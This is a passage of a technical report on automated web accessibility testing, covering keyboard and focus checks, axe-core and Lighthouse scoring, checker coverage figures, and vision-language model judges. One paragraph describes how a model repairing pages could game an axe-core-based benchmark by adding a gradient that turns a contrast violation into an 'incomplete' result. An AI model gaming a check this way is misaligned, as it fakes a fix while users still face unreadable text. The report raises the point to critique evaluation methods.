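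Mishra and colleagues argue that a convincing record of a keyboard trap has to identify the component, the exit actions tried and what happened to focus after each one.

A language model that reads the log can make the same mistake. Ge and colleagues describe a car search in which a list of makes was open with "Jeep" selected. Pressing Tab closed the list and kept the selection. The model reported a failure because focus had not moved, although the key press had done something useful and another Tab would probably have moved focus.

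Some components hold focus on purpose. A modal dialog should keep Tab moving among its own controls, and it is not a trap if Escape or a close button works. A code editor may use Tab to insert an indent, which satisfies 2.1.2 if the page lists the key that moves focus out. So the judge has to try the standard keys and read the page's instructions. If no standard key works and the page lists no other, that is strong evidence of a trap.

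### Checking the focus indicator

The DOM identifies which element has focus, but not whether the user can see the focus. Computed styles help, but they can mislead. A rule that removes the browser's outline is harmless if the author has replaced the outline with a shadow, a border or a new background. An outline that is present in the styles can still be invisible because its colour matches the background or because the surrounding box cuts it off.

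To check that keyboard focus is visible, the judge needs the DOM to locate the focused element, and screenshots with and without focus to see what changes there. A single screenshot may show a ring around the "Show password" button, but the ring could be a permanent decoration while focus is somewhere else.

A program can compare the pictures with and without focus pixel by pixel, including a margin around the element because outlines often lie outside it. Something else, such as an animation or an advertisement, may also change between the pictures, so it helps to take a second picture without focus and ignore any pixels that differ between the two unfocused pictures. Text fields need several pictures with focus, because the blinking text cursor can serve as the indicator and a single picture may miss it. All the pictures should be at full resolution, since shrinking them can blend a thin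 outline into its surroundings.

If no pixels change when an element receives focus, the user has no visible sign of focus there. But a pixel comparison would also detect a change from white to the palest grey, which most people couldn't see. Criterion 2.4.7 sets no minimum size or contrast for the indicator, although the requirements for non-text contrast may also apply. The AAA criterion 2.4.13, Focus Appearance, requires the indicator to cover an area at least as large as an outline 2 CSS pixels thick, and those pixels must have a contrast ratio of at least 3:1 between the focused and unfocused states. A judge testing for AA can't fail a page on this measure, but can use it to choose which indicators to check more closely.

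For 2.4.11, the judge compares the position of the focused element with that of anything on top of it. Suppose a cookie banner covers the bottom 120 pixels of a window 800 pixels high, starting 680 pixels from the top. A footer link between 700 and 718 pixels fails because it is completely hidden when it receives focus, while a link between 670 and 688 pixels passes because it is partly visible. The test has to use the window as the visitor sees it, because a full-page screenshot can put a fixed banner in a different place relative to the link.

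Focus can also land on an element that the user cannot see. The accessibility manual of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes a keyboard user who is frustrated when focus goes to a mobile navigation menu that is hidden in the desktop view. In a Tab walk, the active element is then outside the window or behind other content, and the screenshot does not change.

Mishra and colleagues had a tool for inspecting focus indicators, but the 40 criteria they built agents for did not include 2.4.7 or 2.4.11. Their results therefore do not show how well agents can judge whether focus is visible.

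### BAGEL and testing with a real screen reader

Researchers automated keyboard tests before language models could operate a browser. *Detecting and Localizing Keyboard Accessibility Failures in Web Applications* (2021) presented a technique for finding keyboard failures and locating them in the page. A 2025 patent by Chiou, Alotaibi and Halfond, *Detecting keyboard accessibility issues in web applications*, describes a program that builds a model of keyboard navigation from the DOM and from interaction with the page. Each state in the model represents an interface the page displays.

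BAGEL, which the same group published in 2023, navigates web pages by keyboard and looks for barriers that prevent or hinder movement. It achieved high precision and recall on real web applications. *Detecting Dialog-Related Keyboard Navigation Failures in Web Applications* applied automated testing to dialogs. Ge and colleagues note that BAGEL tests whether individual steps work, not whether a person can complete a task.

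Screen reader users can move through a page in other ways besides pressing Tab. In *Automated Detection of Web Application Navigation Barriers for Screen Reader Users*, Jain, Huq and colleagues (2025) watched five blind participants use a travel website and identified three strategies. The participants pressed Tab to move between controls, Down Arrow to read line by line, and quick keys to jump to a type of element, such as B for the next button.

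The researchers then built A11yNavigator, which operates NVDA, a widely used screen reader for Windows. The tool first lists the page's clickable elements, including divs with click handlers. It then moves through the page with each strategy and reports any listed element it does not reach. In a separate test, it focuses each element, presses Enter or Space, and compares the states NVDA records before and after, such as "collapsed" and "expanded".

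Jain and colleagues ran it on 26 popular websites, most in both a desktop layout and a layout 320 CSS pixels wide, and checked the reports by hand.

| Problem | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Tab does not reach the element | 90 | 85 |
| Quick keys do not reach it | 93 | 86 |
| Down Arrow does not reach it | 9 | 7 |
| Enter or Space has no effect | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 207 | 193 |

Overall precision was 93.24 per cent. The 193 confirmed issues include some defects more than once, because the same element can count once for each strategy and again in the second layout. Some false reports came from pages that changed during the test. For example, a carousel might replace a card before the tool reached it.

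The recall figure is less reliable. Jain and colleagues searched six of the websites by hand, found two issues that the tool had missed, and report a recall of 98.97 per cent. That equals 193 / 195, so the calculation appears to combine confirmed issues from all 26 sites with misses from only six. One of the six was ScienceDirect, where the tool found only two issues. Even if the other five were the sites with the most issues, the six would total 127 confirmed issues, so recall would be at most 98.4 per cent and could be much lower.

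Down Arrow reached almost everything, but it took a median of 100.5 key presses per website, compared with 41.5 for Tab and 28.5 for quick keys. It also moves NVDA's reading position without moving keyboard focus, so it doesn't help sighted people who use a keyboard without a screen reader.

Many of the unreachable elements had a click handler but could not take focus, like the "Create account" div, or were links without an href. Others would be hard to find without a screen reader. The header on Capital One's website had the role dialog, and NVDA treated it as a separate area that Down Arrow and the quick keys did not enter.

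The controls that did not respond failed for more varied reasons. On the Indian railway booking site IRCTC, dropdown menus had correct ARIA attributes but opened with a mouse and not with Enter. On the perfume site Fragrantica, a "Privacy Manager" button had no code attached to it, so it presumably did nothing for mouse users either. Testing each control with both a click and Enter would distinguish keyboard failures from controls that don't work at all.

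A full test with all three strategies took an average of 234 minutes per website, although the parts can run in parallel.

### Live, saved and generated pages

Live websites change between tests and often block automated visitors, so researchers often work with saved copies. Mishra and colleagues tested agents on such copies, and the agents found most of the keyboard failures that non-interactive models missed. But the team flagged 10 of the 78 failures it took from auditors' reports as depending on behaviour unavailable in the saved copies.

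If the copy has lost its scripts, a judge can report false failures and miss real ones. A custom menu that handled the arrow keys on the live site will ignore them in the copy, and a keyboard trap that a script created will disappear. Without server responses, the sign-up form also can't show the error for an email address that is already in use, so the judge can't check where focus goes when that error appears.

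Generated pages are easier to test in this respect because the judge usually has the original code and can run it with its scripts intact. Anything that depends on a server still needs a substitute for that server, such as a local program that returns the error message.

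## How rule-based checkers such as axe-core reach a verdict

A test program loads a page in a browser, puts it into some state and calls axe-core, which applies fixed rules to that state and returns a list of results. Axe-core does not press keys or click anything itself. Two runs on the same page in the same state should therefore agree, which makes axe-core attractive for judging pages. But its results cover only the elements that its rules select, and some results are not verdicts.

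### One run and one rule

According to Deque's *Axe API documentation*, the tester loads the page, changes the configuration if necessary, calls axe.run and saves the results. Axe-core skips hidden regions such as closed menus and dialogs, so the tester has to open each one and run the checker again.

The rule button-name requires buttons to have an accessible name. Suppose that the first icon button on the sign-up page has the aria-label "Show password" and the second contains only a drawing. The rule then works as follows:

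1. **Select the elements.** According to Deque's *Axe Developer Guide*, each rule has a selector, which picks out elements by tag or attribute, and may have a function that filters them further. Here the selector finds both icon buttons.
2. **Run the checks.** A check is a small test of one condition, such as whether the button contains readable text or has an aria-label that isn't empty. It returns true, false or, if it cannot tell, undefined.
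3. **Combine the answers.** A rule sorts its checks into three lists. At least one check in the "any" list must pass, every check in the "all" list must pass, and no condition in the "none" list may hold. The checks for button names are in the "any" list, because one source of text is enough.
4. **File the result.** The first button passes because of its aria-label. The second fails every check and becomes a violation.

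Axe-core returns four lists. "Violations" contains the elements that failed a rule, "passes" contains those that passed, and "incomplete" contains those axe-core could not decide. "Inapplicable" contains the rules that had no elements to test, such as the rules for video on a page without any.

Each entry in the violations list covers one rule and lists every element that failed it. Five buttons without accessible names therefore produce one entry with five elements, so a study that reports a number of violations needs to specify whether it counts entries or elements.

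The "Create account" div does not appear in the results for button-name, because the rule's selector matches only button elements. If the developer gave the div the role button, another rule would test its name and pass it. The table shows what axe-core would probably return for the page's five original defects.

| Defect | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grey helper text | Violation | Its contrast ratio is below 4.5:1 |
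| Small icon buttons close together | Violation, if the WCAG 2.2 rules are on | Version 2.2 introduced the minimum target size |
| "Create account" div | No result for its role or keyboard access | No rule looks for click handlers on a plain div |
| alt="image" | Pass | The alt text is not empty |
| Positive tabindex values | Violation of a best-practice rule | The rule reads the attribute and does not test the order |

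Each rule has tags that give its WCAG version and level, or mark it as only a best practice. If a tester selects only the rules for WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA, axe-core reports just one of these five defects, the helper text, as a violation.

### Why "incomplete" is not a pass

Text over a photograph is a typical incomplete result. Deque gives two general causes of incomplete results, a technical limit on what a rule can test and a JavaScript error during the run. Deque's *Axe Javascript Accessibility API*, an older version of the documentation, also describes a setting that marks every failure of a rule for human review instead of reporting a violation. The incomplete list can therefore include readable captions, unreadable captions and checks that crashed.

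A benchmark that counts only violations treats incomplete results as passes. Suppose two generated pages each have 40 pieces of text. The first uses plain backgrounds, and axe-core passes 36 pieces and fails 4. The second places all its text over a photograph, and axe-core marks all 40 pieces incomplete. Counting only violations gives the second page a perfect contrast score, although axe-core has not determined whether any of its text has enough contrast.

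The same problem affects repairs. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) accepts a model's repair if the new HTML parses, its structure is close to the original and axe-core finds fewer violations than before. A model could put a pale gradient behind the grey helper text on the sign-up page. Axe-core could then no longer determine the background colour, so it would probably report an incomplete result instead of a violation. The repair would meet all three conditions without making the text easier to read.

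Keeping the incomplete results takes little effort. A benchmark can report their number next to the number of violations and send the elements in question to a person or to a model given the screenshot.

### How Lighthouse calculates its score

Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, runs a subset of axe-core's rules and reduces the results to a score from 0 to 100. Google's *Lighthouse accessibility score* explains that each audit is either a pass or a fail, and that the score is an average weighted by axe-core's ratings of how seriously each problem affects users. Only audits that apply to the page count, as Unlighthouse's *Lighthouse Accessibility Audit Guide* points out. If audit i has weight w_i, and p_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then:

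score = 100 × Σ(w_i × p_i) / Σw_i

Suppose 12 audits apply to a page, six with a weight of 10 and six with a weight of 7, for a total weight of 102. A button without an accessible name fails an audit with a weight of 10, so the page scores 92 / 102, or about 90 out of 100. Fifty such buttons would produce the same score, and a developer who fixed 49 of them would see no improvement in it. On a page with more varied content, where the applicable weights total 204, the same failure gives a score of about 95. The score is therefore a poor measure of how many barriers a page has, and differences in score between pages partly reflect their kinds of content.

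Scores from different Lighthouse versions are not directly comparable either. Between versions 10 and 11, Google added 13 accessibility audits and changed every audit's weight, so a page could get a different score without any change to its code.

A page can score 100 in Lighthouse and still be unusable with a keyboard. Suppose the developer of the sign-up page darkens the helper text, enlarges both icon buttons, gives them names and deletes the tabindex attributes. If the rest of the page passes, the score is 100, even though the alt text is still "image" and the "Create account" div still prevents keyboard users from signing up. Lighthouse lists manual keyboard checks, but they don't affect the score.

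*Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021* describes how British government monitors tested websites. They ran Deque's axe extension, manually checked the issues it flagged, and then tabbed through each page to look for barriers that automated tests were unlikely to find.

### Why checkers disagree

Other rule-based checkers include IBM's Equal Access, QualWeb from the University of Lisbon, and WAVE from WebAIM, an accessibility organisation. They all examine a page's code and styles, but they can report quite different problems for the same page.

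One reason checkers reach different verdicts is that they have different rules. Axe-core passes the alt text "image", while WAVE can flag it as suspicious. In its annual report on a million home pages, WebAIM (2025) counts images with "questionable" alt text, which includes file names and words such as "graphic", separately from images with missing alt text.

The checkers also handle uncertain cases differently. Axe-core lists them as incomplete, Equal Access puts them in a "needs review" category, QualWeb issues warnings and WAVE shows alerts. This affects how many barriers a tool is credited with finding. For *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* (2018), the UK Government Digital Service ran 13 tools on a page with 142 deliberate barriers. It counted the barriers each tool reported outright, then added those the tool only flagged for a person to check. These are the results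 for seven of the tools.

| Tool | Reported outright | Reported or flagged for checking |
|---|---|---|
| SortSite | 40% | 40% |
| WAVE | 30% | 39% |
| aXe | 29% | 30% |
| FAE | 28% | 50% |
| Asqatasun | 25% | 47% |
| Google ADT | 17% | 17% |
| Nu Html Checker | 13% | 16% |

SortSite ranks first when only outright reports are counted, but FAE and Asqatasun overtake it when flags are included. The result for axe hardly changes. A tool can raise its score with flags included by flagging almost everything, and the published results leave out false alarms, so they cannot show which tool would save an auditor the most time.

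Checkers may also have tested different states of the page. A cookie banner may cover the form in one run but not another. At phone width, the navigation links may be inside a closed menu, which axe-core does not test. A script may add content after one checker finishes and before another starts. To compare the rules themselves, a researcher has to run every checker on the same loaded page, at the same window size and in the same state.

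### The shared ACT rules

W3C publishes Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) rules to reduce differences in how people and programs interpret WCAG. Several test rules from earlier sections are ACT rules, including *Text has minimum contrast* and *Image has non-empty accessible name*. An ACT rule states which elements it applies to and what must be true of them. It also lists its assumptions and provides short examples of code that should pass, fail or fall outside the rule. Developers can run their checker on these examples to find where it differs from the shared interpretation.

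Deque's *List of Axe HTML 4.13 rules* matches axe-core rules to ACT rules. For instance, axe-core's rule for alternative text on the clickable areas of an image map corresponds to ACT rule c487ae. These matches make it easier to tell whether two checkers apply a requirement differently or test different things.

Checkers that use ACT rules can still give different results, because their developers choose which of the rules to implement, add rules of their own, and decide how to present uncertain results. An image can also pass an ACT rule without meeting the WCAG criterion behind it. For example, the alt text "image" passes a rule that only checks whether a text alternative exists, but it doesn't convey what the image shows, as the criterion requires.

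### What coverage percentages count

Claims about how much of accessibility a checker can test range from about 20 to more than 80 per cent. Most of the figures are several years old, and they are percentages of different things.

| Figure | Date | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Common estimate before 2021 | WCAG success criteria that a program can test |
| 13–40% | 2018 | Barriers planted on one page, for 13 tools |
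| 57% | 2021 | Individual issues in Deque's audits |
| Over 80% | 2022 | Issues that Deque's automated and guided tests can catch during development |

The 57 per cent figure comes from Deque (2021), which analysed more than 2,000 audits covering over 13,000 pages. Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* distinguishes between measuring progress by success criteria and measuring it by the volume of issues, and the company argues that the lower estimate rests on a poor definition of coverage. Counting by criterion does give a rare problem as much weight as one that appears on every page.

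Counting by volume has the opposite weakness. Suppose a page has 50 pieces of pale text, one keyboard trap and one video without captions. A checker that finds only the pale text finds 50 of the 52 issues, or 96 per cent, but detects failures of only one of the three criteria, and a keyboard user may still get stuck. Contrast has a large effect on such counts in practice, accounting for 29.6 of the 51 errors that WAVE detected on an average home page in WebAIM's 2025 scan.

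Deque's sample probably favours automation as well. All the audits were first audits for new customers, whose websites may still have had many problems that a checker could find. On a site whose developers had already fixed everything axe-core reported, axe-core would find almost none of the remaining issues.

The 2021 figure also includes failures of criterion 4.1.1 (Parsing), which WCAG 2.2 has since dropped. *What Does X% of Issues Mean?* (Roselli, 2022) later added a calculation by Steve Faulkner, who told a conference in 2023 that leaving out 4.1.1 reduces the 57.38 per cent to 31.16. If Faulkner removed these issues from both the automated findings and the total, 4.1.1 must have accounted for at least 38 per cent of all issues in the sample. If he removed them only from the automated findings, the minimum is 26 per cent, but the result is no longer a share of the remaining issues. The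 objection to counting an obsolete criterion is sound, but what the 31 per cent means depends on which calculation Faulkner used.

The figure of over 80 per cent from Deque (2022) is for semi-automated testing, in which the software guides a person through questions it cannot resolve automatically, so the increase over 57 per cent does not come from better rules.

Planting barriers avoids the bias in Deque's sample because the testers know which barriers are on the page. But the result depends on which barriers they chose, and it doesn't show how often each one occurs on real websites. HTTP Archive, which publishes a regular report on the state of the web, still cites the government's comparison as evidence that popular tools detect less than half of accessibility errors, although the tools have changed a good deal since 2018. More recent studies compare axe-core with human audits of the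 same pages, and a later section gives axe-core's precision and recall.

### The WebAIM Million

Each year WebAIM runs WAVE on the home pages of the top million websites, after the browser has applied their scripts and styles. It counts a barrier as an error only if the barrier noticeably affects users and very likely fails WCAG at level A or AA. WebAIM notes that a page without detected errors may still be inaccessible.

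In the 2026 edition, WebAIM (2026) found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) reports the edition's other figures, which the table compares with those for 2025.

| Home pages with | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any detected WCAG failure | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
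| Images without alt text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form fields without labels | 48.2% | 51% |
| Empty links | 45.4% | 46.3% |

Web accessibility has roughly returned to its 2024 level, when WebAIM found failures on 95.9 per cent of pages and an average of 56.8 errors per page. Missing alt text became less common in 2026. WebAIM suggests that the rise in errors reflects greater use of third-party frameworks and AI-assisted coding. This is plausible, but the scan does not identify which pages a model helped to write, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of larger, more complex pages.

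McSaveney finds the figures for ARIA more telling. Its use rose by 27 per cent in a year, and pages with ARIA averaged 59 errors, against 42 for pages without it. But the averages in 2025 were 57 and 27, so the gap narrowed from 30 errors to 17. Errors rose mostly on pages without ARIA, which does not suggest that badly written ARIA caused the increase. Some of the change may also come from sites that adopted ARIA and so moved from one group to the other.

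The failure rate reported by a large scan depends on which results it counts. For *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, Davies (2026) ran Lighthouse and axe-core on 59,400 product pages from online shops. At least one automated WCAG check failed on 96 per cent of the pages, but only 64 per cent had a problem that axe-core rates as critical. Both percentages leave out checks that need human judgement, so neither measures how many customers could complete a purchase.

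## How vision-language models judge a page

Vision-language models can do some checks that rule-based checkers leave to people, such as whether alt text fits its picture. They have no fixed rules, so what they find depends on the pictures, code and instructions they receive. These inputs differ a good deal between published judges, and most judges described as visual also receive the page's code.

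### From a page to a verdict

A typical judge works in six steps:

1. A browser loads the page at a chosen window size.
2. A program takes one or more screenshots.
3. The program shrinks the screenshots to a size the model accepts.
4. It adds text about the page, such as the HTML, some computed styles or the accessibility tree.
5. It adds a prompt that names one criterion or a whole list of faults.
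6. The model writes an answer, and the program extracts a verdict from it.

The screenshot determines which parts of the page the model can judge. A full-page screenshot includes the footer but may be very tall. Suppose a page is 1440 pixels wide and 7200 high, and the model accepts at most 1500 pixels on the longer side. The program then has to shrink the screenshot to about a fifth of its height and width, which reduces a 16-pixel-high line of text to about 3 pixels. Several shorter screenshots keep more detail, but they take more computation to process and can cut an element in two.

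The model can lose further detail when it converts a picture into a limited number of tokens, the units it processes. Mehta and colleagues reduced each screenshot from 1200 by 1500 pixels to 448 by 544, and the model they used turns a picture of that size into 238 tokens. Each token therefore covers about 86 by 88 CSS pixels of the original page, which is enough to contain both icon buttons on the sign-up page and the gap between them.

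Adding structure changes which questions the model can answer and how it can answer them. If the HTML of the sign-up page contains the colour #999999, a model can work out from the text alone that the contrast is too low, and might give the same verdict if the screenshot were blank. The accessibility tree contains no colours, so a model given the tree and a screenshot has to judge contrast from the pixels, but it does not have to work out names and roles from the HTML.

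A prompt about one criterion can include just the elements that matter for it, but this approach requires a separate model call for each criterion. A prompt about all the criteria needs only one call but has to fit the whole page. The prompt's wording also matters. When Fathallah and colleagues had models correct faulty alt text and labels, they found that the answers tended not to draw on the screenshot unless the prompt explicitly instructed the model to consider it.

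In the last step, a technical failure can be counted as a verdict. Mehta and colleagues' program looks for a block of labels in the answer and, if it finds none, records the page as having no faults. Before training, their model failed to produce a valid block for 20 per cent of pages, often because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. A label can also hide a mistake if it gives only the type of fault. For example, a target-size label may be correct for the page even if the model identified the wrong button.

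### The inputs behind a "vision" score

Mishra and colleagues gave their non-interactive vision-language judges an accessibility tree as well as a screenshot, so they do not call this image-only assessment. The same caution applies to several better-known systems. UCI's *Enhancing Web Accessibility* presents GenA11y, which checks one WCAG criterion at a time. Fathallah and colleagues' AccessGuru combines axe-core with a model. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair pages in *WebAccessVL*.

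Some vision-language models judge a page from a screenshot alone, but mostly for tasks other than assessing its accessibility. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Web Accessibility Audit with MLLMs as Copilots*, gave models screenshots and asked whether the page contained a form, a search bar, contact details or other components that an auditor would want to inspect.

| System | Picture | Other information about the page |
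|---|---|---|
| GenA11y | Screenshots | HTML and style properties |
| AccessGuru's model | Full-page screenshot | HTML |
| WebAccessVL | Screenshot | HTML and a rule-based checker's report |
| Mehta and colleagues | One to four reduced screenshots | HTML |
| Mishra and colleagues, non-interactive judges | Screenshot | Accessibility tree |
| Gu and colleagues, component recognition | Screenshot | None |

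In the test by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o found 98.8 per cent of the search bars and 90.5 per cent of the forms, but only 43.2 per cent of the contact details. A search bar has a familiar shape, whereas contact details may be a line of small text in the footer. The precision figures are harder to use. For CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, the paper reports precision of 79.09, recall of 92.72 and F1 of 95.33. F1 combines precision and recall and must lie between them, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Recognising a form is also a different task from checking whether its fields have labels in the code.

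Any of the other five systems could score high even if the model got most of its answers from text. To find out what the picture contributes, researchers have to run the same judge with and without it.

### Selecting evidence for each criterion

GenA11y first extracts the page elements relevant to a criterion, then asks a language model whether they violate it. This way, the model does not have to search thousands of lines of code for the few that matter. On the sign-up page, a judge built this way would receive the illustration and its alt text for criterion 1.1.1, and the link texts for the criterion on link purpose.

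UCI reports that GenA11y has a precision of 94.5 per cent and a recall of 87.61 per cent. On real websites, it found on average eight more types of violation than a combination of existing tools. According to Aljedaani and Mollik, the model was GPT-4o and the recall corresponds to 516 issues. The next best tool, IBM's checker, reached 38.20 per cent. In an ablation, the same model found 57 issues when it received the raw HTML and 127 when GenA11y selected the elements. The ablation did not remove the screenshots, so it does not measure how much they helped.

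When Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026) reran GenA11y with four models from 2026 in *InterA11y*, its recall fell sharply to an average of 31.0 per cent, and 39.2 per cent of its reports were false. The different test cases are a more likely cause than the newer models. The 682 small cases covered ten criteria that often need manual or interactive testing, including four on keyboard use and focus for which GenA11y had no instructions. GenA11y's original score applies to the criteria and faults in its own test sets, not to accessibility in general.

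### Dividing the work with a rule-based checker

Fathallah and colleagues sort faults into three categories to decide which tool should look for each. In a syntactic violation, something is missing or malformed. In a semantic violation, something is present but meaningless. A layout violation is a visual or structural barrier, such as the pale helper text. AccessGuru uses axe-core to detect syntactic and layout violations and GPT-4o to detect only semantic ones, so GPT-4o never has to estimate a contrast ratio to detect a fault.

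For the semantic check, GPT-4o receives the HTML, a full-page screenshot 1440 pixels wide and a list of fault types. The model must copy the HTML of each element it reports. The program looks for that code in the page and discards the report if there is no match. This removes reports of invented elements, but a false claim about a real element still gets through.

On 16 web pages, AccessGuru reported 82 syntactic, 15 layout and 104 semantic violations, so more than half of its findings came from the model. The researchers checked the findings by hand but did not list all the faults on each page, so they report neither precision nor recall. They also observed that the model sometimes made up violations or attributed them to the wrong element.

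The evaluation of repairs is more thorough. On 250 syntactic and layout violations, AccessGuru with GPT-4 reduced the average severity score by 84 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the best of three earlier prompting methods. Two annotators with accessibility experience judged that it had resolved 53 of 55 semantic violations. Only 6 of those 55 concerned alt text, while 18 were mismatches between the declared language and the text. Most of the others involved links, labels and headings. The 53 repairs are good evidence that a model can write better labels, but they depended very little on its ability to interpret an image.

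Some of the missing information was in neither the HTML nor the picture. For example, the model cannot write an accurate replacement for a "Click here" link to rep123.pdf without opening the file. AccessGuru's corrections for such links were among those that differed most from what human developers wrote.

### Repair with a checker's report

WebAccessVL comes closest to directly comparing how models judge pages with and without a screenshot, although its task is repair. Zheng and colleagues took 1,500 pages from a collection of synthetic websites and had each one corrected by hand, which took about 7 to 10 minutes per page. They trained models on 500 pages and tested them on the other 1,000. Each model received the HTML, a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot and a report from IBM's rule-based checker listing each violation and its location. After the model rewrote the page, the checker ran again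 and returned any remaining violations for another attempt.

The pages started with an average of 5.34 violations. The best trained model, based on Google's Gemma 3, reduced this to 0.211, while GPT-5 without special training left 1.681. Most of the improvement came from training on corrected pages. Gemma 3 left 4.427 violations before training and 0.440 after training without the report. Adding the report lowered this to 0.352, and repeated attempts lowered it to 0.211.

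To measure the value of the picture, Zheng and colleagues compared text-only models with vision-language models. These runs did not use the checker's report.

| Model | Text only | With screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no special training | 2.929 | 2.918 |
| Qwen 3, no special training | 5.185 | 5.227 |
| Qwen 3, trained on corrected pages | 2.670 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.2, trained on corrected pages | 1.119 | 0.451 |

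*Average violations left per page*

Without special training, the screenshot made almost no difference. After training, the models with vision left far fewer violations. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training teaches a model to extract the visual features that matter for accessibility. That is plausible, but the models in the two columns differ in more than their input. The Llama models differ in size, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The Qwen models are about the same size as each other, but they are separate models with different earlier training. A better test would run one vision-language model with and without the screenshot.

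The measure also favours text. Zheng and colleagues class 35.8 per cent of the original violations as visual, mainly insufficient text contrast, but IBM's checker had found all of them without interpreting a picture. The same checker guided the manual corrections, produced the reports and counted the remaining faults. A model trained this way learns to satisfy that checker, and the count leaves out any problem the checker misses. Mishra and colleagues make a related distinction between repairing a fault that someone has pointed out and finding one independently.

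It is also unclear how well the repairs preserved the design. Structural accuracy is the share of repaired pages whose picture closely matches the hand-corrected version. The paper's text claims 90 per cent, but its results tables show about 2 per cent for the best models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their threshold for a match is too strict, and 30 participants did prefer their system's versions in half of 390 choices among three systems.

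### Training a small critic on injected faults

Mehta and colleagues trained a detector small enough to run on every generated page. It is a vision-language model from the Qwen3-VL family with about 4 billion parameters. For each page, it answers 19 yes-or-no questions about interface quality. Five are based on WCAG criteria, five concern manipulative design, six concern principles of perception and attention, and three concern visual composition.

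They built the training data in four steps:

1. Language models rewrote real web pages as clean, self-contained ones, using Tailwind, a system of ready-made style classes. The class border-gray-300, for example, produces a light grey border.
2. A much larger model, the teacher, recorded which of the 19 principles each page already violated. The researchers left those out of the scoring.
3. The teacher edited the HTML to introduce a particular fault. A browser rendered the result again.
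4. The teacher compared the code and pictures from before and after, and decided whether the fault was really there and noticeable. If it was not, the teacher tried again up to three times.

The result was 9,251 training pages and 500 test pages, each with one to three injected faults. Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. The score, or reward, was F1:

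F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of faults the model correctly reported, FP the number of false reports and FN the number of faults it missed. Suppose a page has two injected faults, and the model reports one of them and a third that does not exist. TP, FP and FN are then all 1, and the reward is 2 / 4, or 0.5. Accuracy would have been a poor reward because most principles are intact on any page. If 15 principles count towards the score and two are violated, a model that always answers "no fault" has an accuracy of 87 per cent and an F1 of 0.

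Training raised overall F1 from 36 to 84 per cent, precision from 44 to 94 and recall from 30 to 76. The table lists the accessibility and composition principles and the source in which, according to Mehta and colleagues, each fault can be detected.

| Principle | Detectable from | F1 before (%) | F1 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-text contrast | HTML | 0 | 64 |
| Semantic structure | HTML | 58 | 92 |
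| Target size | HTML | 42 | 84 |
| Page language | HTML | 44 | 86 |
| Error identification | HTML | 31 | 89 |
| Even spacing | Screenshot only | 4 | 94 |
| Visual balance | Screenshot only | 39 | 99 |
| Content fits its container | Screenshot only | 0 | 92 |

A small part of the gain came from better formatting, which raised valid answers from 80 to 96 per cent of pages. If the unreadable answers were spread evenly, the untrained model's recall was about 37 per cent on pages with valid answers, compared with 30 per cent across all pages. With 96 per cent valid answers, its F1 would have been about 40, so most of the improvement must have come from better verdicts.

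### Did the untrained model ignore the screenshot?

Mehta and colleagues argue that the untrained model relied on the HTML and made little use of the screenshot. They cite its near-zero scores on non-text contrast, spacing and container fit, which they say require looking at the page. They interpret the large gains on these principles after training as a sign that the model learned to use the screenshot. They did not test this explanation directly, since they never ran the model without the HTML or without the screenshot.

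The scores only partly fit the explanation, and the untrained model apparently made poor use of both the screenshot and the HTML. Visual balance is supposed to be detectable only from the screenshot, yet the model scored 39 per cent on it, slightly more than its overall score. Non-text contrast is on the paper's list of faults detectable from the HTML, so a score of 0 means the model failed to use the code as well. It also scored only 44 per cent on page language, which can be detected only from the HTML.

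The model may have misinterpreted some of the questions, because the prompt names the principles without defining them and "content container fit" is not a standard term. A model could detect a large, nearly empty box in the screenshot but not report it because the prompt doesn't explain that it counts. Training on thousands of scored pages would link each label to examples, which would raise the model's scores even if its use of the screenshot stayed the same.

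The trained model could have scored 94 per cent on spacing without using the screenshot, because the teacher injected every fault by changing the HTML. To create a badly fitting container, for instance, the teacher could add a class that makes a box 320 pixels high around a single line of text. A model can learn to associate such classes with the fault.

A direct test would be to run the trained model with only the HTML, with only the screenshot, and with both. Pairing the faulty HTML with the clean page's screenshot would be even more informative, because the verdict would show which input the model relied on when the two conflict. Most of the material for this test already exists, since the pipeline renders each page before and after each injection.

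### What the critic's scores leave open

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the labels. The teacher injected the faults, verified them and determined which principles were intact, in both the training and test pages. It also belongs to the same model family as the critic and may share some of its weaknesses. The team trained one model with one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

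The contrast labels do not match WCAG's 3:1 threshold very well. The teacher's instructions are to make borders and icons "nearly invisible", for example by changing border-gray-300 to white. In Tailwind's standard palette, gray-300 is #D1D5DB, which has a contrast ratio of only about 1.5:1 on white. A text field identified only by this border therefore failed criterion 1.4.11 before the teacher changed it. The verification instructions give the contrast of a gray-400 border on white as roughly 3:1, but it is about 2.5:1. If the teacher accepted such borders as clean, the critic learned to separate faint borders from almost invisible ones. A score of 64 per cent on that task is weak evidence of how well the critic judges borders close to 3:1.

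Faults may also be more frequent in these pages than elsewhere. The pages contain about 1.9 injected faults on average, so a precision of 94 per cent implies roughly one false report for every 11 pages. If faults were ten times rarer and the model gave false reports at the same rate per page, precision would drop to about 61 per cent. Naturally occurring faults may also be less obvious than the injected ones, which a teacher had to find noticeable.

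The list of principles further limits the critic. It covers only two of the five defects on the sign-up page, the small icon buttons and the clickable div. Its contrast principle applies to borders and icons, so it doesn't cover the grey helper text. The list has no question about alt text, and the researchers deliberately left out anything that requires keyboard use.

### Typical errors and measuring tools

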